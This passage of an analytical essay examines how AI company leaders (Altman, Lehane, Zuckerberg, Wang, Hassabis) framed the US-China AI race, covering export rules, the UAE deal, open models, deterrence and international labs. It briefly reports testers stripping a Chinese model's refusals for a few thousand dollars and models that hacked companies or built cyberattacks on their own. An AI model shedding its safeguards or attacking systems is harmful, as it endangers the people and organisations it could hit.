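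Training data affects how good a model is, and Chinese labs probably won't ask American authors for permission to use their books. But a company that loses fair use can still pay for data, as OpenAI was already doing through licences with the Associated Press and other publishers. Nobody could license the whole web, which is the best point in Lehane's favour, but much of the dispute is about price. Later in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and this did not stop it from competing with Chinese labs. OpenAI also had a direct interest in the outcome, because The New York Times was suing it over its training data.

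The export proposals would affect China more directly. In January the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many chips the middle tier could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but remove the caps.

- The top tier would include allies and other low-risk countries that committed to "democratic AI principles".
- The middle tier would contain only countries that had let restricted chips leak to China.
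- China and a few countries aligned with it would remain at the bottom, without access to American AI.

Lehane supported the existing controls on chip sales to China and suggested extending them, for example to more of the chips used to run models. He also wanted other countries to ban Huawei's chips. If compute matters as much as Amodei thinks, these measures could slow Chinese labs. They would also enlarge OpenAI's market, and Lehane was open about this. He recommended that the government think in terms of a "Total Addressable Market", which he defined as the whole world except China and its few allies. The two aims can conflict, because chips can reach China through the new customer countries that move into the top tier.

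Lehane also wanted the government to buy more AI. Federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. He proposed a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, for example being incorporated in the US and having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. He also asked for funding for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as nuclear work. The link to China is plausible here, since the armed forces cannot benefit from a superior model if they cannot use it. The ranking requirement would have favoured OpenAI over a small company that builds on other firms' models.

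### OpenAI for Countries and the Gulf

On 7 May OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to carry out its export strategy. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build datacenters, supply their citizens with a localised ChatGPT and set up funds for start-ups. In turn, partners would invest in Stargate. OpenAI presented the programme as a clear alternative to authoritarian AI, which governments would use to consolidate power. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that expansion abroad would also be a key to making OpenAI's massive investments pay off.

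Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a serious strategic argument for the programme the next day, at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing recorded in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said that the main factor in the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and cited Huawei's telephone networks as evidence that the first supplier in a country is difficult to replace.

OpenAI's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt (GW) cluster in Abu Dhabi built with the local company G42, nationwide access to ChatGPT, and Emirati investment in the American Stargate. Fortune (2025) reported that MGX, one of the American Stargate's four initial funders, is also based in Abu Dhabi.

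OpenAI called the new partnership "rooted in democratic values". When it launched the programme, it had given three examples of democratic AI: people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". A monarchy can let its subjects use ChatGPT and let companies compete, but the limit on government control is much harder to reconcile with a state whose citizens cannot vote out their rulers and which has imprisoned critics such as Ahmed Mansoor for what they wrote online.

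After the hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman in writing why the UAE was a trustworthy partner. In his reply, printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, Altman said that the country had spent years planning to become a leader in using AI, and that American companies should not "sit on the sidelines". This is a reason for OpenAI to want the business, but gives little reason to trust the UAE. Altman added that OpenAI's programme aligned nations around free expression and safeguards against surveillance. When Schatz asked what the UAE could do to make Altman reconsider, Altman named no specific action, but replied that partners would have to meet American security standards and comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

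OpenAI's paper on security for the programme is more specific about theft than about repression. The company promised to control access to its models and to review the risks before each deployment. It described its goal as a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". In the Gulf, "democratic" therefore mainly meant AI supplied by an American company with the US government's approval, close to how Altman had used the word in his op-ed.

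The best defence of the deal is that the UAE would build datacenters anyway, and that American suppliers can impose conditions that Chinese ones would not. Smith told the senators that the Biden administration's caps could drive customers in places like the UAE and Saudi Arabia to Chinese alternatives. OpenAI could also cut off a government that used its models to hunt dissidents, although that would punish an investor in its own datacenters. America worked with many autocracies during the Cold War, and doing so again may be wise. But the case for it depends on keeping these countries away from China, and calling the deal "democratic" does not strengthen that case.

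### Altman's testimony and his doubts about chip controls

Altman testified at the same hearing, on 8 May 2025, about two years after he had asked senators to license AI developers. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" but was confident that it would arrive during Trump's presidency. He wanted an American-led version of AI to prevail over an authoritarian one, repeated the op-ed's claim that infrastructure is destiny, and promoted OpenAI for Countries.

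Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to require "heavy handed prior approval" for AI, as he thought the European Union did. Altman said it would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had proposed licences only for models much more capable than those of the time, so his answer did not strictly contradict that proposal. But he now expected AGI within four years and did not mention licences in his answer. He told Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient, though he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the government's standards institute needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman thought it could be helpful but was not needed.

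As in the op-ed, Altman thought America's lead was insecure, and he now put it at "not a huge amount of time". He wanted "the whole world on the U.S. stack", from chips to applications. He argued that products that improve through everyday use could give American companies an advantage that rivals could not match with good chips and models alone. He admitted he was "talking my book". Popular products bring a country money and influence, but they are a poor guide to its military strength, because an army can use a good model that has no other customers.

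In August 2025 Altman told reporters that he was worried about China and that his instinct was that chip export controls do not work, since China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. Five months earlier, OpenAI had suggested extending those controls, and in the op-ed Altman had asked only for clear rules. His views on restricting China changed, while his requests for more American datacenters and exports hardly did. Building more at home makes sense whether or not the controls work, and it was also what OpenAI most needed.

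### The "electron gap"

In autumn, OpenAI shifted its focus to electricity when describing the Chinese threat. OpenAI (2025) counted 33 nuclear reactors under construction in China and none in the United States. On 27 October, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. He called the difference the "electron gap" and recommended a national target of adding 100 GW a year.

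To reach that goal, he wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI datacenters, servers and grid equipment. He also asked for grants and loans for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of materials such as copper and rare earths, and faster environmental reviews. He repeated the request for pre-emption and proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private capital would help fund secure datacenters for defence and intelligence.

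The link to China is stronger for electricity than for state laws or copyright, because China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, while American companies can buy the chips but may have to wait years for power. Export controls lose much of their value if American chips sit idle. Lehane mentioned a transmission line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete, and wrote that some essential equipment took more than two years to arrive.

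Still, the electron gap is a crude measure of the AI contest. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time. The new capacity also served a country with four times America's population and much more heavy industry. Smith had told the senators that his industry would account for only 15% of the additional electricity America needed. OpenAI's whole commitment for Stargate was 10 GW, a tenth of what Lehane wanted the country to add every year.

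Lehane reported that Stargate was ahead of schedule, with nearly 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment already planned. This makes it hard to see why datacenters needed a tax credit. If investors would have built a datacenter anyway, a tax credit mostly transfers money from taxpayers to its owners. Faster permits and new transmission lines would remove a real obstacle, and would also help households and OpenAI's competitors.

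### Whether fewer rules make a country safer

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the March submission in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He challenges this belief with an argument meant to persuade even readers who care only about national security.

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
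- Regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- The lead is worth more than the safety a country gives up for it. He expects weak rules to help hostile states with information warfare in the near term, and later to put bioweapons within reach of many more people. In the long term, countries would rush to deploy AGI that they could not control.

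Abiri is least convincing about innovation. He writes that investment flows toward regulated markets, but Cruz, citing a European Commission report, said that EU firms receive only 6% of global AI start-up funding. Altman told the same hearing that OpenAI's new features often reach Europeans late because of the approval process there. Europe has other handicaps, such as fragmented capital markets, so regulation may not explain most of the difference.

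A defender of OpenAI could also use Abiri's point about short leads against him, because a rule that delays American labs by three months would use up half of a six-month lead. Chinese companies also release powerful models that anyone can download, some with weaker safeguards, so a terrorist could get help from a Chinese model however strictly America regulates its own. And OpenAI still wanted safety testing, but by federal experts, who could in principle be stricter than any state.

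This is a good reply to slow and costly rules that bring little safety. It does not work against rules that protect Americans regardless of who built the model, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Nor does it work against rules that protect the lead itself, such as a compulsory standard for guarding model weights against theft. Lehane suggested security requirements of this kind for datacenters abroad, but only voluntary cooperation for American labs.

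## Zuckerberg on open models and Wang on an "AI war"

Mark Zuckerberg doubted that American companies could keep their model weights from China. On 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed, he published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, Meta's newest family of open-weight models. Most of the letter explains why openness would benefit developers and Meta, but Zuckerberg also answered the objection that publishing a model gives it to the Chinese government.

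### The case for giving models away

Zuckerberg first argued that American models could be stolen, because the country's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to stop a determined state. (The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it would fit only on a large drive.) If all American models were closed, he expected a few large companies and hostile governments to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He also thought closed development made it less likely that America would lead, because its advantage over China was open, decentralised innovation. He concluded that American companies should publish their models and work closely with the government and allies, who could then make the best use of each advance.

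Altman also feared that models would be stolen, but he asked for better security. Even when security is poor, stealing a model takes time and can fail, and only the thief gets a copy, whereas publishing the model gives a copy to every government and criminal group on the same day. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore good for a model that China would steal within weeks, but much weaker if the theft would take a year.

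He also exaggerated what small companies lose when models are closed, since they can still pay for access. But they cannot run a closed model on their own servers, or stop the supplier from changing it or raising the price.

Meta had its own reasons to favour open models. Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for closed providers, a remark Nolan (2025) recalled a year later in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Meta sells advertising, so a free model hurt OpenAI's business more than its own. Llama's licence also gave Meta some control by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

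### Llama for the armed forces

Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but in early November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers had used an older version to develop defence applications for the Chinese military. The ban had restrained American contractors more than the Chinese army, because the contractors obeyed the licence.

Days later Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Scale was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* relayed a report that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access.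 In September 2025 the US government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), made Llama easier for civilian agencies to obtain and said they would keep full control of their data.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in more detail that America could gain power by giving models away. He expected the world to settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. If the standard were American, the infrastructure, factories and banks that used it would depend on American technology.

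However, his two examples confer very different amounts of power. Google influences Android phones because it controls the main app store and many of the updates. Nobody has that kind of control over Linux, which anyone can copy and maintain. A downloaded model is closer to Linux because it keeps working without its developer. The developer influences users mainly through the model's built-in behaviour and the prospect of a better version.

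### Meta's retreat and return

Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model. But this caution fits badly with his argument that China can steal closed models anyway, since closing them would then give little protection against China. It makes more sense as a defence against terrorists and criminals. In 2024 he had expected larger institutions with more computing power to keep those groups in check.

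Meta announced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. Four months later, Zuckerberg returned to open models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that can run on a laptop, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. She suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

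Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay, warning against concentrating control of superintelligence in a few companies or governments. He also wanted America and its allies to build energy capacity faster. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted two critics. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, asked why Meta thought anyone could control superintelligence when existing models, including Meta's, had already hacked other companies. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

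### Wang's advertisement

Alexandr Wang used more warlike language than any of the other executives. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post saying that America must win the "AI war", as he recounted in an interview transcribed by GoTranscript. In a letter to Trump published by Scale AI, which he still led, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He made five requests:

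- The government should outspend China on putting AI to use, and divide the money roughly as leading technology companies do: 60% for compute, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms.
- A task force should review regulations that affect the AI workforce.
- All federal agencies should make their data usable for AI by 2027.
- The new National Energy Council should launch a plan within 100 days to give America the cheapest energy in the world.
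- Agencies should look for gaps in existing AI rules, and the government's standards institute should develop ways to test frontier models.

Wang's proposals were mild for someone who spoke of an "AI war". He did not ask for weapons, emergency powers or tighter chip controls, and most of his requests would make sense even if China had no AI industry. He was also more willing than Altman to have the government set standards for testing.

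Wang's budget advice is the most doubtful part. He said the government spent about 90% of its AI money on algorithms, and he treated the difference from industry's spending as a mistake. But governments often pay for basic research because companies do too little of it, while companies already buy plenty of chips. He also had a direct interest in the formula, because it would assign $300 million of every $1 billion to data, which Scale sold.

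Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion in June 2025 and made Wang its chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) explained that such deals are harder for regulators to block because they stop short of a full acquisition.

### The case against a Manhattan Project for AI

In March 2025, six weeks after the advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned the United States against a Manhattan Project for AI, a crash government programme to build superintelligence before anyone else.

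AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, from Hendrycks's centre, sets out the reasoning. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, every country is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the datacenters. A government that expects such attacks may decide not to build superintelligence.

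"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The paper still urges America to compete, for instance by making more chips at home, and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Wang, one of its three authors, could therefore ask for cheap electricity in January and oppose a bid for dominance in March without contradicting himself. But a president who took the word "war" literally might well conclude that he needed a Manhattan Project for AI, which Wang advised against in March.

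The paper's argument seriously challenges Amodei's hope of turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. However, deterrence requires each side to recognise what it is trying to deter. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, whereas a datacenter looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to serve customers or to develop the next generation of AI.

Suppose a government rates defeat by a rival's superintelligence as a loss of 100, and the retaliation it expects for bombing a datacenter as a loss of 30. If bombing would certainly stop the project, the government does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid for superintelligence is above 30%. It could therefore start a war over a datacenter it thought was probably harmless. It could also miss a real bid by a lab that had found a way to use fewer chips.

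In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics by stressing that deterrence needs "the right set of stabilizing measures". Inspections could help rivals tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, but they would require some of the cooperation needed for an agreed halt, which Hendrycks and Khoja dismissed as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". A forum commenter objected that the supposedly more realistic alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with attacks on power plants and datacenters, sounds like a hot war. Deterrence has the advantage of not needing a treaty to begin, but it is much more dangerous without one.

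### Chinese open models in American companies

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and American companies were building products on them. In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint investigation based partly on documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarised what they found:

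- Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

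The three companies are not a representative sample. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. The best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model once and run it for years, or test it and never use it again. Spending figures are little better, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

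This evidence supports Zuckerberg's claim that open models spread widely and that America would suffer if it left their development to others. The chairmen reached a similar conclusion and called for a national effort to build American open models. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), thought the United States was not competing seriously in cheap open models.

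But Zuckerberg had also expected openness to help America keep a lasting first-mover advantage. Llama's large head start did not last, probably in part because of Meta's retreat. Llama might have kept its users if Meta had kept publishing models as good as the Chinese ones. Still, DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. If switching is that easy, an American standard will last only while American models offer better value.

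Easy switching also weakens the chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is far less work than a national replacement programme. A company can also keep using a downloaded model if the developer changes its terms, and running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The chairmen have a stronger case for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, because, as Composer 2 showed, a buyer may not know that a product contains a Chinese model.

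China may gain more power from using open models at home than from Airbnb's use of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots. On this account, a country can gain industrial strength from AI without having the best model. Using the models this way also produces real-world data for improving them, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The commission, which advises Congress, thought this helped China stay near the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

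Chinese releases also provide evidence about the danger of open weights from any country. The chairmen described a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that, for an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zuckerberg hopes that large institutions will keep smaller attackers in check, but this depends on the defenders being ready. According to press reports cited by the chairmen, an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

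Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and preferred to remove obstacles for American ones. The chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure but did not propose a general ban, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. They disagreed more over distillation. Zuckerberg wrote in August that developers should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", while the chairmen wanted to punish Chinese labs for extracting capabilities from American models. Under Zuckerberg's principle, governments could still punish the use of fake accounts but would have little reason to object to the copying itself.

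## Hassabis's calls for international scientific cooperation

While Altman, Amodei and Wang argued about how America could stay ahead of China, Demis Hassabis proposed that countries finish building AGI together. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He calls himself a scientist first and an entrepreneur second. In 2024 and 2025 he explained his position mostly through brief remarks in interviews, and did not publish a detailed plan of his own until July 2026.

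### A laboratory, a monitor and a wider body

In October 2023 Hassabis told the Guardian that governments should "start with something like the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and build up from there. The IPCC's scientists assess published climate research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The panel does no research itself and has no power to give orders. In the same remarks, relayed by the trade publication OODA Loop, Hassabis hoped for a later "Cern for AI safety", after the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI projects. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), he said that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI.

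He later gave the laboratory a much bigger job. On Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he described a CERN for AI as the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. By February 2025 his plan had three parts:

- a laboratory like CERN, where researchers from many countries would take the last steps to AGI together
- a monitor like the IAEA, which would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere
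- a wider body, something like a technical United Nations, in which many countries would help decide how to use the systems.

DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported the laboratory and the monitor again that April.

The laboratory's new purpose changes what companies would have to give up. If it only does safety research, it can study the companies' models while they go on competing. A laboratory meant to build AGI has to replace the companies' own projects or become one more competitor. Some campaigners have accepted this and proposed making the most advanced AI research illegal everywhere except in a single international facility. Hassabis did not explain what would happen to the AGI projects at OpenAI, Anthropic or his own company.

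He also did not expect governments to act soon. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios that the need for rules grew as AGI came closer. "But it has to be international," he said, because otherwise nations would compete. He cited climate change as an example of how difficult the world finds such cooperation. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's joint statement. In April, when Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked what kept him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation, between companies as well as countries. On 2 June, at SXSW London, he called international cooperation the most important thing but said it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*.

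### Why CERN is hard to copy

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that no single country could afford. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the member states pay for the laboratory and run it through a council. Each state sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority decides. CERN's main task has been to provide very expensive equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider. Its founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available.

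Physicists pooled their money because they had no other way to get a large accelerator, whereas Google can train a frontier model without help from France or OpenAI. A shared laboratory could offer AI companies more safety and public trust, but not equipment that they could not otherwise buy. It would also struggle to keep up with them. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimated that a European version would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Per year, that is several times CERN's budget but only about a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate.

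Commercial secrecy would be another obstacle. Chatham House points out that a public laboratory that does not build the best models would depend on companies to share their data and designs, and would learn about new dangers late. Testing a model properly may also require a copy of it, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. A laboratory that did build AGI would not depend on companies in this way, but it could hardly publish its results as CERN does. Hassabis himself has called the release of a model's weights a "one-way door", because nobody can take them back.

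CERN also benefited from studying a subject that neither side in the Cold War expected to yield weapons. From 1967 its physicists worked with a Soviet institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow. Governments do expect weapons from AI, so each would worry about what its rivals' scientists were taking home. Juijn and colleagues therefore limit foreign partners to "like-minded" countries and surround the work with several layers of security. They want the laboratory to help Europe compete with the United States and China. Their plan uses the name "CERN" to mean pooled European money rather than the cooperation between rivals that Hassabis means by it.

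Another difficulty is that CERN's voting rule would give the United States and China, where most of the leading labs are, the same vote as Portugal. Chatham House values the rule because it stops any one state from abusing its position. But the United States has never been a full member of CERN, and it would have far more to lose in a laboratory for AGI.

Hassabis's own forecast leaves little time to set up an international laboratory. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, and CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. In April 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, so a laboratory that took eight years to set up might just have been ready in time. By July 2026 he was writing of "only a few short years". A datacenter is quicker to build than a particle accelerator, because its owners can keep adding chips and servers, but governments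 would first have to agree on members, funding and secrecy.

### What an inspector could find

The IAEA mostly does accounting. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors then check the records, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples, which can reveal secret enrichment. They try to notice in time if anyone diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

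For AI, an inspector would have to count chips, which leave no dust to detect, and the count would not show what their owners used them for. The number of chips needed for a given project also keeps falling, while the agency's figure for uranium has stayed the same for decades. Amodei estimates that training costs fall by 4x a year. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a project that needed 100,000 chips one year would need about 6,000 two years later.

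OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that a monitor could track the biggest clusters by their chips and electricity use. This would probably work for at least some years if governments gave the monitor access. It would be much less useful for detecting a small, efficient project in an ordinary datacenter. The IAEA has had similar trouble with secret sites. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s but discovered the country's weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

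The IAEA can inspect only the facilities that the five official nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose to open within their borders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed mainly to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and it did not put existing arsenals under inspection. The most dangerous AI projects are likely to be in the United States and China, so an AI monitor with the IAEA's powers would have limited access to the projects it most needed to inspect. Hassabis was asking for something stronger than the IAEA, and the comparison understated how new it would be.

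### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025, a week before Hassabis warned in Paris about competing nations, Google published *Responsible AI*, which he wrote with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead". They wanted companies, governments and organisations that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

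The post also announced new AI principles. Google had written the old ones in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The 2018 principles listed things Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles had no such list. Google would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and it promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention in the post that Google had dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance.

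When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Perrigo writes, Hassabis extracted a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The 2018 principles covered the whole of Google but were less strict, allowing it to work with armed forces on, for example, cybersecurity and training. By April 2025 neither restriction remained, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

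Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no and gave two reasons for the change. He said the world had become much more dangerous, and people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that models nearly as good as the best were freely available from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta, so anyone could already use them for anything. He planned to limit custom work to areas where DeepMind was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

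The argument from availability is partly right. An army that can download a similar model loses little if Google refuses to sell, but one that buys from Google also gets secure datacenters, engineers and a better model, none of which it can download. Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" is hard to accept. A company that promises to weigh benefits against risks can accept weapons contracts that a promise not to build weapons would rule out.

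### How to read the two positions together

The simplest explanation is that Hassabis changed his mind about military work and said so. The reasons he gave Perrigo are reasonable, and many other people reached the same view after Russia invaded Ukraine. This does not explain why he kept asking for a worldwide agreement, but he may never have seen a conflict between that and military work. Many physicists in the Cold War helped arm their own country and also campaigned for treaties with the other side.

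Google may also have left Hassabis little choice. Perrigo notes that AGI will require computing power that only a few companies own, which gives Google leverage over him. The new principles applied to all of Google, including a cloud business that wants government customers. Hassabis defended the change in his own words, but the head of a subsidiary can hardly reject his parent company's policy in a magazine interview, so the interview is weak evidence of what he would have done if DeepMind were independent.

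On another reading, he wanted democracies to cooperate first and the rest of the world to join later. The post fits this reading well, as does his appearance at the G7 summit in June 2026, where he and Amodei called for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. But in January 2026 he had said it would be no use for "even the West" to pause AI development without the rest of the world. Democracies can agree on standards among themselves, but by his account they could not make a pause work alone.

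Hassabis probably came to accept that his company's AI would serve Western governments, while still thinking that the risks of AGI itself needed rules that covered China. Both positions can be right, but Google's military work makes the shared laboratory harder to achieve, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a scientific project that depended on a supplier to the Pentagon.

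### What governments would have had to do

Hassabis's proposals gave governments a larger role than those of the other lab heads. Governments would have paid for a laboratory, taken over the last steps to AGI from companies, opened their datacenters to inspectors and given other countries a say in how they used the results. An international institution would eventually have replaced the American companies that Altman and Amodei wanted the state to support.

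In practice Hassabis asked for much less, because he attached no budget, date, list of members or draft treaty to his proposals. Axios noted in February 2025 that he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society. At SXSW he said he wanted "smart, adaptable regulation" at home. Ministers who agreed with him had no specific measures to adopt, whereas OpenAI's proposals that year included tax credits and permit deadlines.

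The exception was the first step he had named in 2023, a scientific panel like the IPCC, and governments created something close to it. At a summit in Britain that November, they commissioned an international report on AI safety, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and advisers from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel later that year. This was a success for the cautious version of his plan, but it also showed the limits of starting with reports, since the American government refused to sign the Paris statement within weeks of the first edition. Climate change, Hassabis's own example, shows the same limits, since global emissions are much higher now than when the IPCC began publishing in 1990.

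### A conditional pause

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes a newsletter by Robert Wright. He said he had always dreamed that scientists would collaborate on the final steps as AGI came close, in something like a CERN, with philosophers, economists and social scientists taking part. But he added that a pause by one company or nation would not help unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

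Wright found this pretty easy to say, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. That is true, but if Hassabis meant it, he was in effect saying that he would rather everyone stopped than be the only one still going. This reverses the top two preferences in the usual game of two racing countries, described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, where a player does best by racing alone (4 points) and second best if neither races (3 points). With those two payoffs swapped, racing is no longer always the better choice, and each player wants to do whatever the others do.

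With these numbers, holding back is worth 4 points if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it races too. A player should therefore hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Mistrust is a bigger obstacle to cooperation in this game than greed, and inspections could reduce some of that mistrust.

The number of rivals makes it much harder to get every company to hold back. In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026), Hassabis counts five or six other leaders in AI, plus the Chinese labs. If there were only six rivals, and he were 90% sure that each would hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all six would do so would be about 53%. So even companies that all sincerely wanted to stop could fail to do so, which supports his insistence on an international agreement over private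 promises.

### The July 2026 framework

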